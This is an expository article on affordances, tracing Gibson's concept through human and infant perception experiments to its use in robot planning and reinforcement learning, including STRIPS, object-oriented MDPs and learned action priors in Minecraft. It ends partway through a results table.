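# Affordances in reinforcement learning: predicting what an agent can achieve from what its surroundings permit

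## What is an affordance, and what does a reinforcement learning agent have to choose?

An affordance is a possibility for action that depends on both an agent and its surroundings. A stool affords sitting to an adult, and a handle affords pulling to a creature with a hand. The American psychologist James J. Gibson coined the word in the 1960s as part of a theory of perception. Designers, roboticists and computer scientists later adopted it, each adapting its meaning.

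In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent (a program, or a robot controlled by one) learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. An agent that treats every action as possible everywhere spends many of its trials on actions that cannot work. If it knew what its surroundings permit, it could skip those actions, and it might also predict which whole tasks it can complete.

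### Gibson's idea

In *The Senses Considered as Perceptual Systems* (1966), Gibson offered the word "affordances" as a substitute for "values", which he found too laden with philosophy. He meant by it "what things furnish, for good or ill". In that book, an observer first registers an object's constant properties, such as its shape and texture, and then detects what the object is good for. By 1979 he had reversed this order. *The Theory of Affordances*, a chapter of his last book, proposed that people notice what they can do with a thing before they notice its separate qualities. It defined the affordances of the environment as "what it offers the animal", including harm. For example, a knife affords cutting, but it can also cut the hand of someone who holds it the wrong way.

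The chapter explains affordances through examples, nearly all of which compare the surroundings with an animal's body. A surface affords support if it is roughly horizontal and flat, large enough for the animal's size and rigid enough for its weight, so a pond supports a water bug but not a person. A seat has to be knee-high, and that height differs between an adult and a toddler. To be graspable, an object needs opposite surfaces closer together than the span of the hand, so a five-inch cube can be grasped but a ten-inch cube cannot.

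*What can I do here?* (Khetarpal, Ahmed and colleagues, 2020) defines affordances mathematically for reinforcement learning. It illustrates the point with water, which affords swimming to a fish but not to a land animal. Gibson, though, wrote that water may afford swimming to a person, but that the person must be equipped for it "by nature or by learning". That phrase groups a body that floats with a skill that has to be acquired, and the two are very different for a learning agent.

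An affordance is therefore a fact about the animal and the environment together. *Towards a logic of affordances* (Gruszczyński, Menchón and colleagues, 2025) treats it as a relation among an actor, an object, and the environment around them both. The environment has to be included because a hand that can grasp a block in the open cannot grasp it under a glass cover.

Gibson insisted that an affordance does not depend on what a person wants or needs. For him, a postbox always affords letter-mailing to any letter-writer in a community with a postal system, and need affects only whether the person pays attention to it. The Gestalt psychologist Kurt Koffka had argued instead that a postbox invites a person to post a letter only when that person has a letter to post. Gibson also allowed that the environment may contain affordances that no animal has yet used. Perceivers can also be wrong about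 affordances, as when someone mistakes a closed glass door for an opening and walks into it.

Psychologists still argue about whether a possibility that nobody could perceive counts as an affordance. Both views appear in the comments on *The Theory of Affordances (Gibson, 1979, Chapter 8)* (2026), an ecological psychology blog post about that chapter. Some commenters reserve the word for possibilities that leave a trace in light, sound or touch, arguing that only those can play a role in a theory of perception. This excludes a change in friction that a walker cannot see coming. Others hold that affordances exist whether or not they can be perceived, and that animals detect some of them. The second usage suits robots better, because whether a drawer is locked matters to a robot and often nothing on the outside shows it. On this usage, a scene either affords an action or does not, and the agent's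 belief about that is separate and may be wrong.

### A drawer, a pot and a block

Imagine a robot arm at a table. Its gripper has two fingers that open to 8 cm. Within reach are a closed but unlocked drawer with a bar handle, a pot 20 cm across under a lid with a knob, and a wooden block 5 cm on each side. An *object-action affordance* is an affordance in the form of a pair, such as (drawer, open), often with the expected effect attached: the drawer ends up open. Some pairs for this scene:

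| Object and action | Afforded to this arm now? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| (drawer, open) | yes | the handle fits between the fingers and the drawer slides |
| (drawer, close) | no | it is already closed, so nothing would change |
| (block, pick up) | yes | 5 cm is less than 8 cm |
| (block, open) | no | the block has no moving part |
| (pot, take off lid) | yes | the fingers close on the knob |
| (pot, grasp round the body) | no | 20 cm is more than 8 cm |
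| (block, put in drawer) | no | the drawer is shut |
| (block, put in pot) | no | the lid is on |

The entries marked "no" have different causes. A person with two hands could grasp the pot round its body, so that entry is due to the arm's limits. Gibson's five-inch cube, at nearly 13 cm, would also be too wide for this gripper. Nobody could open the block. The last two entries depend on the current state of the scene, since once the arm opens the drawer, the scene affords putting the block inside.

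A "no" in the table doesn't rule out getting the block into the drawer, because the table covers only the next move. A task may take several moves, and each move can change the table, so inferring achievable tasks from afforded actions is harder than it looks.

### One word for actions, regions and outcomes

Only some roboticists use "affordance" to mean what the table lists. *Cracking the Code of Action* (2025), for example, prompts a model to write code that takes an image of the agent's surroundings and returns the actions that serve a given intent, with the coordinates where each applies. These actions are clicks on a screen, unlike Gibson's examples involving hands, but an affordance is still something the agent could do.

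In a second usage, an affordance is a part of an object, such as the handle of a mug. Ringe, Pomarlan and colleagues (2025) observe in *The Wilhelm Tell Dataset of Affordance Demonstrations* that the word often has this meaning in robotics. They object that a system trained on labelled shapes learns to pick out handles without having seen anyone hold one, so they filmed 23 people doing small household jobs, such as stabbing an apple with a fork or pouring sugar through a funnel, and published about seven hours of video. *Visual Affordance Prediction* (2025) defines an affordance more exactly, as a region of an object that lets a robot with a particular end-effector (the tool at the end of its arm) perform an action for a particular task. If the definition leaves out the tool or the task, the region may be useless to the robot. *Afford-VLA* (2026) represents the region as a mask, which assigns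 a number between 0 and 1 to every pixel of the camera image. The mask guides a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and an instruction into robot movements.

A labeled region leaves out information a robot needs. *Egocentric Instruction-oriented Affordance Prediction via Large Multimodal Model* (2025) points out that knowing a door handle affords grasping does not tell a robot how to open the door. It therefore makes the affordance depend on the instruction, and acknowledges that this departs from Gibson's view that affordances hold whatever the agent intends. Another problem is that many labels come from watching people. *Cross-Embodiment Affordance Transfer for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) argues that such labels fail to capture how a robot's own body changes what it can do with the object.

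Finally, some researchers use "affordance" to mean a possible result. The survey *From Egocentric Human Video to Robot Manipulation* (2026) describes a method that learns from passively collected interaction data to generate images of how a scene might look later, which a robot can use as goals. At the table, the action sense gives (drawer, open), the region sense gives the pixels of the handle, and the outcome sense gives a picture of the open drawer. Of the three, the picture is closest to a task, and the pixels are the weakest evidence that the arm can do anything. The same survey warns that a correct region does not ensure a motion the target robot can carry out.

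### The agent's choice

The standard model of a decision problem is the *Markov decision process*, or MDP, which Khetarpal and colleagues (2020) write as ⟨S, A, r, P, γ⟩. S is the set of *states*. A state describes the situation, here the arm's joint angles and the positions of the drawer, lid and block. It has to include everything about the past that matters for the future, so a locked drawer and an unlocked one are different states even if they look the same. A is the set of *actions*, and P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. The *reward* r(s, a) is a single number the agent receives at each step, and it defines the agent's goal. For a pick-and-place arm, Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* suggests +1 for each object the arm places and a small penalty for jerky motion.

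The *discount factor* γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks rewards that arrive later. The agent tries to maximise the expected value of its *return*,

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calculates that with γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17. An arm that opens the drawer in fewer steps therefore scores higher. With γ = 0, only the reward from the present step would count.

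A *policy* π(a | s) gives the probability that the agent takes action a in state s. The *value function* Vπ(s) is the expected return if the agent starts in state s and follows π. A *model* is the agent's own estimate of P and r, which it can use to predict consequences before it acts. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a robotics textbook, treats the model as optional, because model-free methods improve the policy by trial and error alone. With or without a model, the agent needs *exploration*, which means trying actions whose results it does not yet know, even though this means passing up actions that already work. An arm that has never pulled the handle cannot know from experience that the drawer slides.

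Options and goal-conditioned policies are two extensions that matter for affordances. An *option* is an action that lasts several steps, with its own policy, a set of states in which it can start, and a rule for stopping. For example, "open the drawer" is an option, whereas "apply two volts to the elbow motor" is a one-step action. A *goal-conditioned policy*, π(a | s, g), takes a goal g as an extra input, so the same policy can pursue different goals, such as an open drawer or a pot with its lid off. In the simplest case, the agent receives a reward of 1 when it reaches g and 0 otherwise.

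At every step the agent chooses its next action, and how much affordances can help depends on what counts as an action. If the actions are motor voltages, affordances rule nothing out, because the arm can apply any voltage whether the drawer is open or shut. But they can rule out options, because an option may work in one state and fail in another. *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot running its pick-up-block option. If the hand is beside the block, the block ends up in the gripper, but from across the room the hand closes on air. Suppose the arm has fifteen options and needs to run six in a row. There are 15⁶ possible sequences, more than 11 million, but only 15,625 if the scene affords just five options at each step.

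Sutton and Barto's notation allows a separate action set A(s) for each state, but they often simplify to one set for all states. Khetarpal and colleagues observed in 2020 that reinforcement learning algorithms usually assume every action is available in every state.

In an MDP, the line between agent and environment also falls inside a robot's body. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* counts the motors, linkages and sensors as environment, on the rule that whatever the agent cannot change at will lies outside it. If a 25 cm gripper replaces the 8 cm one, the agent is the same under this rule but P is different. Gibson's relation between animal and surroundings is therefore part of the transition probabilities, and what an agent learns about its affordances in one body is knowledge about one particular MDP.

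### Achievable, competent, worth doing

Let C(π, s, g) be the probability that policy π completes task g, such as "the block is in the drawer", from state s. The agent's *competence* at the task is C for its current policy. The task is *achievable* if some policy that the agent's body can carry out completes it from s with at least a chosen probability. The threshold is needed because even random movements will very occasionally open a drawer. The task is *worth doing* if completing it raises the return, which depends on the reward. For example, opening a drawer may be achievable for an untrained robot arm even though its current policy would almost never succeed and opening the drawer would not raise the return.

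An agent's competence at a task can never exceed that of the best available policy. Reliable success therefore shows that the task is achievable, but failure may only mean that the agent has not learned it.

The literature often blurs these distinctions. Sutton and Barto describe a robot that collects empty cans and can search, wait or go back to recharge. When its battery is full, they drop recharging from the action set because it would be "foolish", though the robot could still do it. This is harmless in a toy problem, but the action set no longer shows what is possible. If the reward changed (say the charger were about to go out of service), the robot would lack an action it needs. The same chapter illustrates missing competence with a Rubik's cube, which a person may understand exactly and still be unable to solve. Gibson's phrase "by nature or by learning" mixes achievability with competence.

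In 2020, Khetarpal and colleagues formally defined affordances by whether an action brings about its intended outcome, regardless of reward. A coffee machine therefore affords making coffee even to an agent with an upset stomach, for whom drinking it has negative reward. Their 2026 paper separates what an agent can achieve from what is worth doing less clearly. It distinguishes what a robot can physically do, such as picking up a block with nothing on top of it, from "task-specific" intents, but its examples of these intents mix achievability with worth. Placing a block inside another requires a hollow block of the right size, so this example concerns achievability. Stacking blocks becomes useless or even wrong when the job is to put them all in a box, but the robot could still stack them, so this example concerns only worth.

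The distinction determines what an agent may infer from a list like the one for the table. A *prior on achievable tasks* is the probability the agent assigns to each candidate task being achievable here, before trying it. The list can inform this prior. For example, "block in the drawer" looks promising because the drawer opens and the block lifts. But the list can also mislead the agent. The drawer opens and the pot may slide when pushed, yet if the drawer is 10 cm deep and the pot is 15 cm tall, no policy will shut the pot inside. Conversely, the arm cannot grasp the pot round its body, but it may still be able to push the pot to the far end of the table. Does knowing which actions objects permit give a learning agent a useful prior on which tasks it can achieve, and when does that prior mislead it?

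## How well do people perceive what they can do, and how do they learn it?

People predict what they can do whenever they look at a staircase or a narrow doorway and decide whether to go on. Psychologists have tested these judgements since the 1980s, first by changing the surroundings and later by following children as their bodies and skills changed.

### Stairs and doorways

William Warren's study of stair climbing (1984) was the first published experiment specifically on affordances, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science. Warren showed short and tall men pictures of stairs with risers (the vertical part of each step) of different heights and asked which stairs they could climb. The tall men accepted higher risers, but both groups switched from "climbable" to "unclimbable" at about the same ratio of riser height to leg length, 0.88. A biomechanical model of climbing predicted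 that value. At this ratio, someone with 80 cm legs would judge a 75 cm step unclimbable, while someone with 95 cm legs would judge it climbable. Warren also measured the energy that climbers used. They used the least energy when the riser was about a quarter of leg length, and people preferred the look of stairs near that ratio.

Warren and Suzanne Whang (1987) did the same for gaps. Their participants walked through openings from 35 to 70 cm wide, in 5 cm increments. Broad and narrow people alike began to turn their shoulders when the opening was less than about 1.3 times their shoulder width, or about 58 cm for someone 45 cm across. This ratio includes a safety margin, since people could fit through narrower openings without turning.

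Walkers need some way to see size relative to themselves. Warren and Whang proposed that they use eye height, the level at which a person's line of sight would meet the wall if they looked straight ahead. The view itself provides a doorway's width relative to that level, so walkers don't have to estimate it in centimetres.

These results support a prior scaled to the body. If a learner remembers only that it can climb a 70 cm step, that knowledge applies to one pair of legs. If it remembers the ratio of step height to leg length, it can judge steps it has never tried, and a learner with longer legs can use the same ratio. The evidence is narrow, though. Şahin, Çakmak and colleagues (2007) reviewed this research for roboticists in *To afford or not to afford* and noted that in nearly all the experiments, researchers divide one measurement of the environment by one measurement of the body,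 then ask for a yes or no.

Franchak and Adolph (2014), in *Affordances as Probabilistic Functions*, object to the yes or no. Nobody performs an action exactly the same way twice, so near the limit a person sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails. They propose fitting a curve to each person's results. For walking through an opening of width w without turning the shoulders, it is

P(success) = Φ((w − μ) / σ)

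Φ is the S-shaped cumulative normal curve, which rises from 0 to 1. The threshold μ is the width at which the person succeeds half the time, and σ sets how gradually the success rate rises as the opening widens. For a narrow-shouldered woman, μ was 46.6 cm and σ was 0.7 cm, while for a broad-shouldered man, μ was 55.2 cm and σ was 1.4 cm. She would almost always get through a 50 cm opening this way, and he almost never would.

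Such a curve measures competence, which is hard to separate from achievability, as two of Franchak and Adolph's examples show. One woman's threshold for squeezing through doorways rose during pregnancy and fell after the birth because her body changed. In pooled data on 178 infants aged 10 to 18 months, walking experience accounted for 60% of the variation in how steep a slope they could walk down, and age for only 41%. Growth, which changes what a body can achieve, and practice, which mostly changes competence, both shift the same curve.

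### Infants on slopes and at the edge of gaps

Infants are useful for studying how the judgement develops, because within a year they sit, crawl and walk. Karen Adolph followed a group from their first weeks of crawling until after they had begun to walk, testing them on a walkway that tilted from flat to 36° (summarised in Adolph, 2000, *Specificity of Learning*). New crawlers plunged headfirst down slopes far too steep for them. Over the following weeks their judgements improved, until they crawled down safe slopes and slid down or avoided risky ones. When they started walking, they tried to walk down the slopes they had learned to avoid. An infant could refuse to crawl down a slope on one trial and set off down it on foot on the next. The infants learned to judge slopes no faster as walkers than they had as crawlers.

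"Risky" here means risky for a particular infant. *Decisions at the Brink*, a later study of infants at a drop-off, explains that the experimenter first finds the steepest slope each infant can manage, then offers shallower and steeper ones. Otherwise the experimenter couldn't tell whether an infant avoided a slope out of caution or because it was beyond the infant's ability.

Adolph's 2000 experiment compared sitting and crawling in a single session. Nineteen nine-month-olds, who had on average 104 days' experience of sitting and 45 of crawling, faced a gap 76 cm deep with a toy on the far side to lure them. The gap varied from 0 to 90 cm wide. No safety glass covered it, and an experimenter caught any infant who fell. The widest gap that infants could manage on at least two thirds of trials averaged 26.6 cm when they sat and leaned across, and 10.1 cm when they crawled.

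When sitting, infants avoided gaps about as often as they would have fallen into them. When crawling, they badly overestimated their abilities, and six of the 19 attempted every gap, including the 90 cm one. Infants fell on 61% of the trials with risky gaps when crawling, compared with 19% when sitting. They learned little from falling that day. When an infant fell at a gap for the first time, Adolph immediately offered the same gap again, and infants attempted it on 88% of these repeats.

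An infant who had learned that heights are dangerous, or that air does not hold a body up, would have held back in both postures. Adolph's explanation is that infants learn how far they can sway before they topple, and must learn this separately for each posture because a sitting body pivots at the hips, a crawling one at the wrists and a walking one at the ankles, with different muscles to pull it back. A release from the Society for Research in Child Development reports a similar result from her group with an adjustable drop-off. Novice walkers walked over the edge even when the drop was 90 cm, while experienced walkers found other ways down.

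Burnay, Cordovil and colleagues (2021), however, concluded that perceptual learning did transfer from crawling to walking. In *Experienced crawlers avoid real and water drop-offs, even when they are walking*, they tested 25 infants as experienced crawlers, novice walkers and experienced walkers, on a real cliff and on one that ended in water. The infants avoided falling at all three ages. Perhaps they had come to know the apparatus, but Adolph's infants knew her slopes too and still walked down them. The two sets of results remain in conflict over how much learning carries over, but in both, judgement depends on weeks or months of moving about.

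Experienced infants adapt quickly within one posture. Nestlé Nutrition Institute's *The importance of motor skills for development* describes experiments in which researchers gave infants lead-weighted shoulder packs or slippery Teflon-soled shoes. The infants revised their judgements of which slopes they could walk down. They must have learned something general about their own balance, because a memorized list of safe slopes would not have let them adjust. In a second paper, Franchak and Adolph (2014) argue that in adults too, any fixed link between what a person sees and what they can do will eventually fail because the body changes.

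The gap experiment shows why a learning agent should not attach affordances to objects alone. The same infants faced the same gap widths, with a toy as the lure, both sitting and crawling. An entry such as (20 cm gap, reach across) was right for most infants when they sat and wrong for all of them when they crawled.

### Does the affordance belong to the object?

Ecological psychologists, who continue Gibson's programme, disagree about where to put the affordance in a case like this. Michael Turvey treats it as a property of the environment, specifically what philosophers call a disposition. Glass is fragile even when nobody is hitting it, because it would break if someone did. Likewise, a step is climbable even when nobody is near it. Turvey and his co-authors coined the word *effectivity* for the animal's matching disposition, and climbing happens when the two come together. This account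 makes affordances as real and as open to laws as fragility is. It also explains how an animal can act on something that has not happened yet, since the possibility exists before the action. According to the encyclopedia, this has been the standard view since 1981 and the basis of most experiments.

In Koutamanis's (2025) summary, Anthony Chemero (2003) instead defined affordances as relations between an animal's abilities and features of its environment. Chemero objects to dispositions because they never fail when conditions are right, as when sugar dissolves in water, but abilities can fail, as when a healthy adult trips on a level floor. In *Affordances as Properties of the Animal-Environment System* (2003), Thomas Stoffregen argues that if an affordance belongs only to the environment, an animal that perceives it must still combine it with knowledge of itself to know what it can do. Stoffregen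 therefore defines affordances as properties of the animal and environment together.

The infant results don't settle whether Turvey or Chemero is right, because Turvey can say that an infant's effectivities change with its posture. Franchak and Adolph's curves fit Chemero's view better, since they allow for an able person to fail. In practice, both views imply that a learning agent's record of an object is incomplete if it leaves out the agent, whether the missing part is an effectivity (Turvey) or one side of a relation (Chemero).

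### Seeing or working it out

Gibson also held that animals perceive affordances directly. In the encyclopedia's example, an ant comes across a blob of honey. On Gibson's account, the ant perceives that it can eat the blob without first identifying it as honey, remembering that honey contains sugar and concluding that it is food. This requires the light or chemicals reaching the ant to carry enough information to determine whether it can eat the blob. Gibson's followers add that animals create much of this information by moving their eyes, turning their heads and walking closer.

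Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued in 1981 that "picking up" information explains nothing until someone says which properties an animal can pick up. They argued that the laws of optics relate the pattern of light to the surfaces that reflected it, but not to whether something is edible, so the animal has to infer that. Turvey, Shaw and colleagues replied in *Ecological laws of perceiving and acting* (1981) that laws at the scale of animals and their habitats connect what reaches the senses with what the animal can do.

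Warren's ratios can't show whether people see that a step is too high or calculate it. Someone who estimated the step's height and divided it by the remembered length of their legs would give the same answers as someone who simply saw it. Better evidence comes from a patient with brain damage, discussed by the psychologist Joel Norman and described by Şahin and colleagues. She had lost the use of the brain's ventral visual pathway, which serves recognition. She could walk around obstacles and put mail into a slot at the correct angle, yet she could not recognise the objects she was handling. So a person can act on some affordances without knowing what the object is. Gibson's own example of a postbox is harder to explain this way, because the slot has the right shape for a letter, but only someone who knows about the post would expect the letter to arrive.

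Ulric Neisser, a founder of cognitive psychology, accepted that people perceive the local layout directly, but added a separate system for recognising familiar things. He also argued that people's expectations prepare them to look for particular affordances. Learning is also compatible with direct perception. Eleanor Gibson, a developmental psychologist and James Gibson's wife, held that babies learn by mouthing, shaking and reaching for things until they find the information that specifies an affordance. On her account, they get better at noticing information that was already available, rather than constructing a picture of the object and then adding a meaning to it.

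### Competing actions

A scene permits far more actions than anyone takes in it, so a person must somehow select one. According to the encyclopedia, a reader could throw the device they are reading on across the room or crawl under their chair, but such possibilities usually go unnoticed.

The neuroscientist Paul Cisek's *affordance competition hypothesis* proposes that the brain starts to plan several available movements at the same time, and that these plans compete until one is strong enough to go ahead. In the older view, the brain perceives, then decides, then plans a movement. According to *The contribution of brain sub-cortical loops in the expression and acquisition of action understanding abilities*, circuits between the parietal and premotor cortex prepare the plans, while regions that deal with the identity and value of objects bias the competition. The idea grew out of electrical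 recordings in monkeys, according to *How action selection can be embodied*.

Human behaviour gives some support to the idea that people plan rival actions at the same time and that these plans compete. In the experiment in *Computational mechanism underlying switching of motor actions*, people took longer to start a reach when they had to choose between two targets than when they had one, and they were also better at stopping the reach when told to. The delay is weak evidence, because deciding first and planning afterwards would also take longer. The better stopping is stronger evidence, because it fits the idea that two rival plans inhibit each other, so that neither is far advanced when the signal to stop arrives. But *Too much to handle*, a study of people picking out one handled object among several, calls it "far from clear" that the affordances of different objects compete at all.

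Engineers have borrowed the scheme. *A Schema-Based Robot Controller Complying With the Constraints of Biological Systems* describes a robot that runs a quick search for candidate movements, refines them with a second search, and scores them by the reward it predicts. The robot uses affordances to generate the candidates and reward to choose among them, so it judges whether an action is possible separately from whether it is worthwhile.

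### Learning what a strange control does

In research on human-computer interaction, Liao, Todi and colleagues (2021) propose in *Rediscovering Affordance* that people learn affordances by reinforcement learning. In their theory, a person who sees a knob associates its look with hand movements and with how well each is likely to work. If turning fails, the expected value of turning drops, and the person tries something else. For an unfamiliar control, people can generalise from things that look like it, or imagine a movement and predict the result. Imagining a movement takes more effort and corresponds to model-based reinforcement learning.

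Liao and colleagues ran two studies with the same 24 adults. In the first, a few minutes of handling some controls changed what participants expected of another. In each of two rounds, they handled two 3D-printed controls, then looked at a third, circular one they weren't allowed to touch and rated from 1 to 7 whether it would press, rotate, pull, slide or tilt. In one round, the circular training control rotated and the square one pressed; in the other it was the reverse. Participants rated pressing higher after handling a circular control that pressed. Their ratings for rotating hardly changed, which Liao and colleagues attributed to long experience of dials. Ratings for pulling and sliding fell from the first round to the second, by which time participants had handled four controls that did neither.

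The second study used a control that looked like a slider but worked only as a push button. Participants named the most likely action, tried it once, and repeated this until they were satisfied. On the first try, 22 of the 24 chose to slide it, one to rotate it and one to pull it, and all failed. Seven named pressing in the second round, nine more in the third and seven in the fourth. One person concluded that the object did nothing.

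After the first failure, people reported relying more on imagined movement and less on recognising the object. This is plausible, but people's reports of their own mental processes are unreliable. Liao and colleagues also report no significant difference between the mechanisms before the first attempt, but their statistic for that round (10.2, with two degrees of freedom) gives a p-value of about 0.006, which would be significant.

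They then built a simulated arm with seven motors and trained it on buttons and sliders. It earned a reward of 1 for pressing a button 2 cm down or moving a slider 4 cm, minus small penalties for distance from the control and for fast movement. After training, it succeeded in 91.3% of trials with buttons and 94.5% with sliders. A separate classifier learned to label the arm's movements as "press" or "slide". When the arm was given the false slider, it made mostly sliding movements at first, and the reward gradually shifted it to pressing.

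The classifier labels the movements that the arm's policy produces, so the arm's "perceived affordance" is what the policy tends to do. Only one manipulation of each control earns the task reward, so an arm trained this way isn't rewarded for learning that a hand can also rest on a button without pressing it. An agent that must predict what it can achieve in unfamiliar tasks needs affordances that don't depend on the reward, like Gibson's.

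The arm also learned more slowly than people did. It took nearly 40 policy updates, each normally based on many attempts, to reach 90% success on the false slider, while most people found the answer in two to four tries. Liao and colleagues suggest that people were faster because they had handled everyday controls all their lives, could also use recognition and comparison with their own bodies, and are good at learning from very few examples. That lifetime of experience had also led 22 of the participants to try sliding the false slider first.

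## How were objects and their permitted actions first written into planning?

A computer program has no lifetime of experience handling objects, so from about 1970 researchers wrote down, for each object, which actions the surroundings permit and what those actions do. They did this mostly for *planning*, in which a program uses a model to search for a good sequence of actions before taking the first one.

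### Preconditions

*STRIPS* (Fikes and Nilsson, 1971) describes the Stanford Research Institute Problem Solver, a planner for a robot that moved between rooms and pushed boxes. The program stores the state of the world as a list of logical statements, such as AT(BOX1, a), which means that box 1 is at place a. Each action has a description called an *operator*. The operator's *precondition* lists what must be true before the action can happen, its *add list* what becomes true afterwards, and its *delete list* what stops being true.

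The robot can push object m next to item n if m is pushable, the robot is on the floor and next to m, and n is in the same room or is one of that room's doors. This precondition is close to an affordance because it combines the object, the robot's position and the surroundings, but it leaves out the robot's body. PUSHABLE(BOX1) is a fact about the box alone, and the designer could write it only because they already knew how strong the robot was.

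An operator lists only what changes, and STRIPS assumes that everything else stays the same. Nilsson and Fikes (1970) explain why in an earlier technical note, *STRIPS*. A previous system needed an explicit rule that objects stay where they are when the robot moves, and it might have to prove this again after every move.

STRIPS looks for a "relevant" operator, one whose effects would bring the goal closer, and makes that operator's precondition a new goal. It repeats this until it finds an "applicable" operator, one that can run now. Fikes and Nilsson rejected the alternative of trying every applicable operator in each state until the planner reached the goal, because the tree of possible futures would grow too large.

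Suppose the goal in the first section's tabletop example is to have the block in the drawer. Placing it there requires an open drawer and the block in the gripper. Opening the drawer and picking up the block both require an empty gripper, so the arm has to open the drawer first. The entry for (block, put in drawer) in the earlier table was "no", but the search finds a three-step plan of opening the drawer, picking up the block, and placing it inside. If the operators are accurate, an agent can therefore use planning to infer achievable tasks directly from permitted actions, since a task is achievable if some sequence of operators leads to it.

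The operators may not be accurate, though. In one test, the light switch was too high for the robot to reach. STRIPS took 113 seconds to find a plan in which the robot goes to a box, climbs on, climbs off, pushes the box to the switch, climbs on again and turns on the light. The first climb is useless, because the search doesn't look for the shortest plan. The plan followed correctly from the operators, but a footnote adds that the real robot could neither climb boxes nor turn on light switches.

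Fikes and Nilsson later recalled that planning research kept to this simple formulation for many years, often using the representation they had developed for STRIPS.

### States made of objects

In STRIPS, the designer writes the effects of every action. *An Object-Oriented Representation for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Diuk, Cohen and Littman, 2008) keeps the objects but lets the agent learn the effects. In its *object-oriented MDP*, a state is a set of objects, each belonging to a class with attributes such as position. The designer also supplies relations between classes, such as touchN(taxi, wall), which is true when a wall is immediately north of the taxi.

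Taxi is a standard test problem in which a taxi on a grid picks up a passenger and delivers them. In an ordinary MDP, the agent has to learn separately for each cell that driving north into a wall fails. In the object-oriented version, it learns one rule for all walls. If touchN(taxi, wall) is true, the action North has no effect, and otherwise the taxi moves up one cell.

Their learning algorithm, DOORMAX, finds such rules by comparison. Suppose the taxi drives east successfully twice, once with a wall on its west side and once without, and everything else the designer listed is the same. The algorithm then drops the west wall from the condition for driving east. If an action changes nothing, the algorithm stores the current combination of relations as a failure condition and predicts failure whenever that combination recurs. Where it cannot yet predict an action's result, it assumes the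 highest possible reward, which leads the agent to try the action.

On a 5 × 5 grid, DOORMAX needed 529 steps to learn the best policy for a set of test trips, compared with 1,676 for a similar algorithm that described states by separate variables instead of objects. On a 10 × 10 grid, which had 14 times as many states, DOORMAX needed 821 steps and the other algorithm needed 19,866. DOORMAX saved experience more than computation, since each of its steps took about 21 times as long on the larger grid as on the smaller one.

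Diuk and colleagues also tried the 1982 video game Pitfall, where the agent had to cross the first screen. After 494 actions it had learned several rules, including that "up" on a ladder raises the character and that walking right into a wall does nothing. When restarted, it crossed the screen in 94 actions, the fewest possible.

A single failure is conclusive in these games because they are deterministic, so the same action in the same situation always has the same result. A robot learns much less from dropping a block once, since the same action may succeed next time. Carlos Diuk, writing as Diuk Wasser, later gave algorithms for random outcomes in his doctoral dissertation. The designer still defined the object classes, and in Pitfall a hand-made routine identified objects by clusters of colour.

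### Rules for what to consider

An object-oriented description makes it easy to state rules that hold in many different worlds. Abel, Barth-Maron and colleagues, in *Affordance-Aware Planning*, used this in 2014 to speed up planning in Minecraft, a video game in which players place and destroy blocks. They define an affordance as a mapping

⟨p, g⟩ → A′

where p is a precondition on the state, g is a type of goal, and A′ is the subset of actions worth considering when p holds and the agent's goal is of type g. They wrote five by hand:

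| The agent is | Its goal is to | Actions to consider |
|---|---|---|
| near a trench | reach a place | place a block, jump |
| on open ground | reach a place | move |
| near a wall | reach a place | destroy a block |
| near a furnace | make gold | place a block |
| near ore | make gold | destroy a block |

In each state, the planner considers only the actions listed in at least one rule that applies. Abel and colleagues measured planning effort by counting *Bellman updates*, each of which recalculates the estimated value of one state from the results of its available actions. Their main planner, real-time dynamic programming (RTDP), simulates many runs from the starting state and updates only the states it passes through. The handwritten rules cut its number of updates by a factor of 4.5 in one task and more than 180 in another.

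They also tried learning the rules. The program paired every precondition with every goal, solved up to 1,000 tiny worlds of 3 × 3 × 3 blocks, and counted which actions the best policies used when each pair applied. Each learned rule then randomly drew the number of actions to allow, and then the actions themselves, with probabilities based on the counts. This is meant to let any action turn up eventually, whereas a handwritten rule excludes an action for good. In the largest test world, RTDP needed 8,344 updates without rules, 5,100 with learned rules and 1,458 with handwritten ones.

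### Learning which actions are optimal

A year later, Abel, Hershkowitz and colleagues (2015), in *Goal-Based Action Priors*, stated the idea as a probability. Let Q\*(s, a) be the best return the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s with goal G, and let V\*(s) be the best it can expect from s. The optimal actions are those that lose nothing:

A\* = {a : Q\*(s, a) = V\*(s)}

The prior is the probability that action a belongs to A\*, given yes-or-no features φ₁, …, φₙ. Each feature pairs a precondition with a goal and equals 1 when both match the current situation.

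In the hard version, an expert names the features that support each action. If at least one of them is on, the probability is 1. Otherwise it is 0 and the planner drops the action. Abel and colleagues acknowledge that these probabilities are unrealistic, since an agent that knew exactly which actions were optimal would not need to plan, and they use the probabilities only to filter actions.

In the soft version, the program learns the probabilities from small worlds that it can solve completely. It goes through every state of every solved world and counts how often each action was optimal, and how often each feature was on when it was. It then combines the counts with Bayes' rule, on the simplifying assumption (known as naive Bayes) that the features are independent once it is known whether the action is optimal:

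P(a ∈ A\* | φ₁, …, φₙ) = P(a ∈ A\*) × ∏ P(φⱼ | a ∈ A\*) / P(φ₁, …, φₙ)

Suppose that opening the drawer was optimal for the arm in 200 of 1,000 practice states. The feature "the drawer is shut and the goal is to put something in it" was on in 150 of those 200 states and in 50 of the other 800. When the feature is on, the probability that opening the drawer is optimal is 150/(150 + 50) = 0.75. When it is off, the probability is 50/(50 + 750), or about 0.06.

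The planner drops an action only if its probability is below 0.2/|A|, where |A| is the number of actions. With ten actions the cutoff is 0.02, so the arm would still consider opening the drawer at a probability of 0.06. Abel (2015) explains in his master's project, *Learning to Plan in Complex Stochastic Domains*, that the standard decision rule for naive Bayes had removed too many actions.

For training, Abel and colleagues generated 20 small worlds for each of five goals, with 1,000 to 10,000 states each, and supplied 51 features. Solving them took about an hour on a computing grid. The 100 test worlds had between 50,000 and a million states. Each step cost 1 point and each step into lava cost 10, so a reward nearer zero means a better plan. The table gives average planning time and reward:

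| Goal | No prior | Handwritten prior | Learned prior |
|---|---|---|---|
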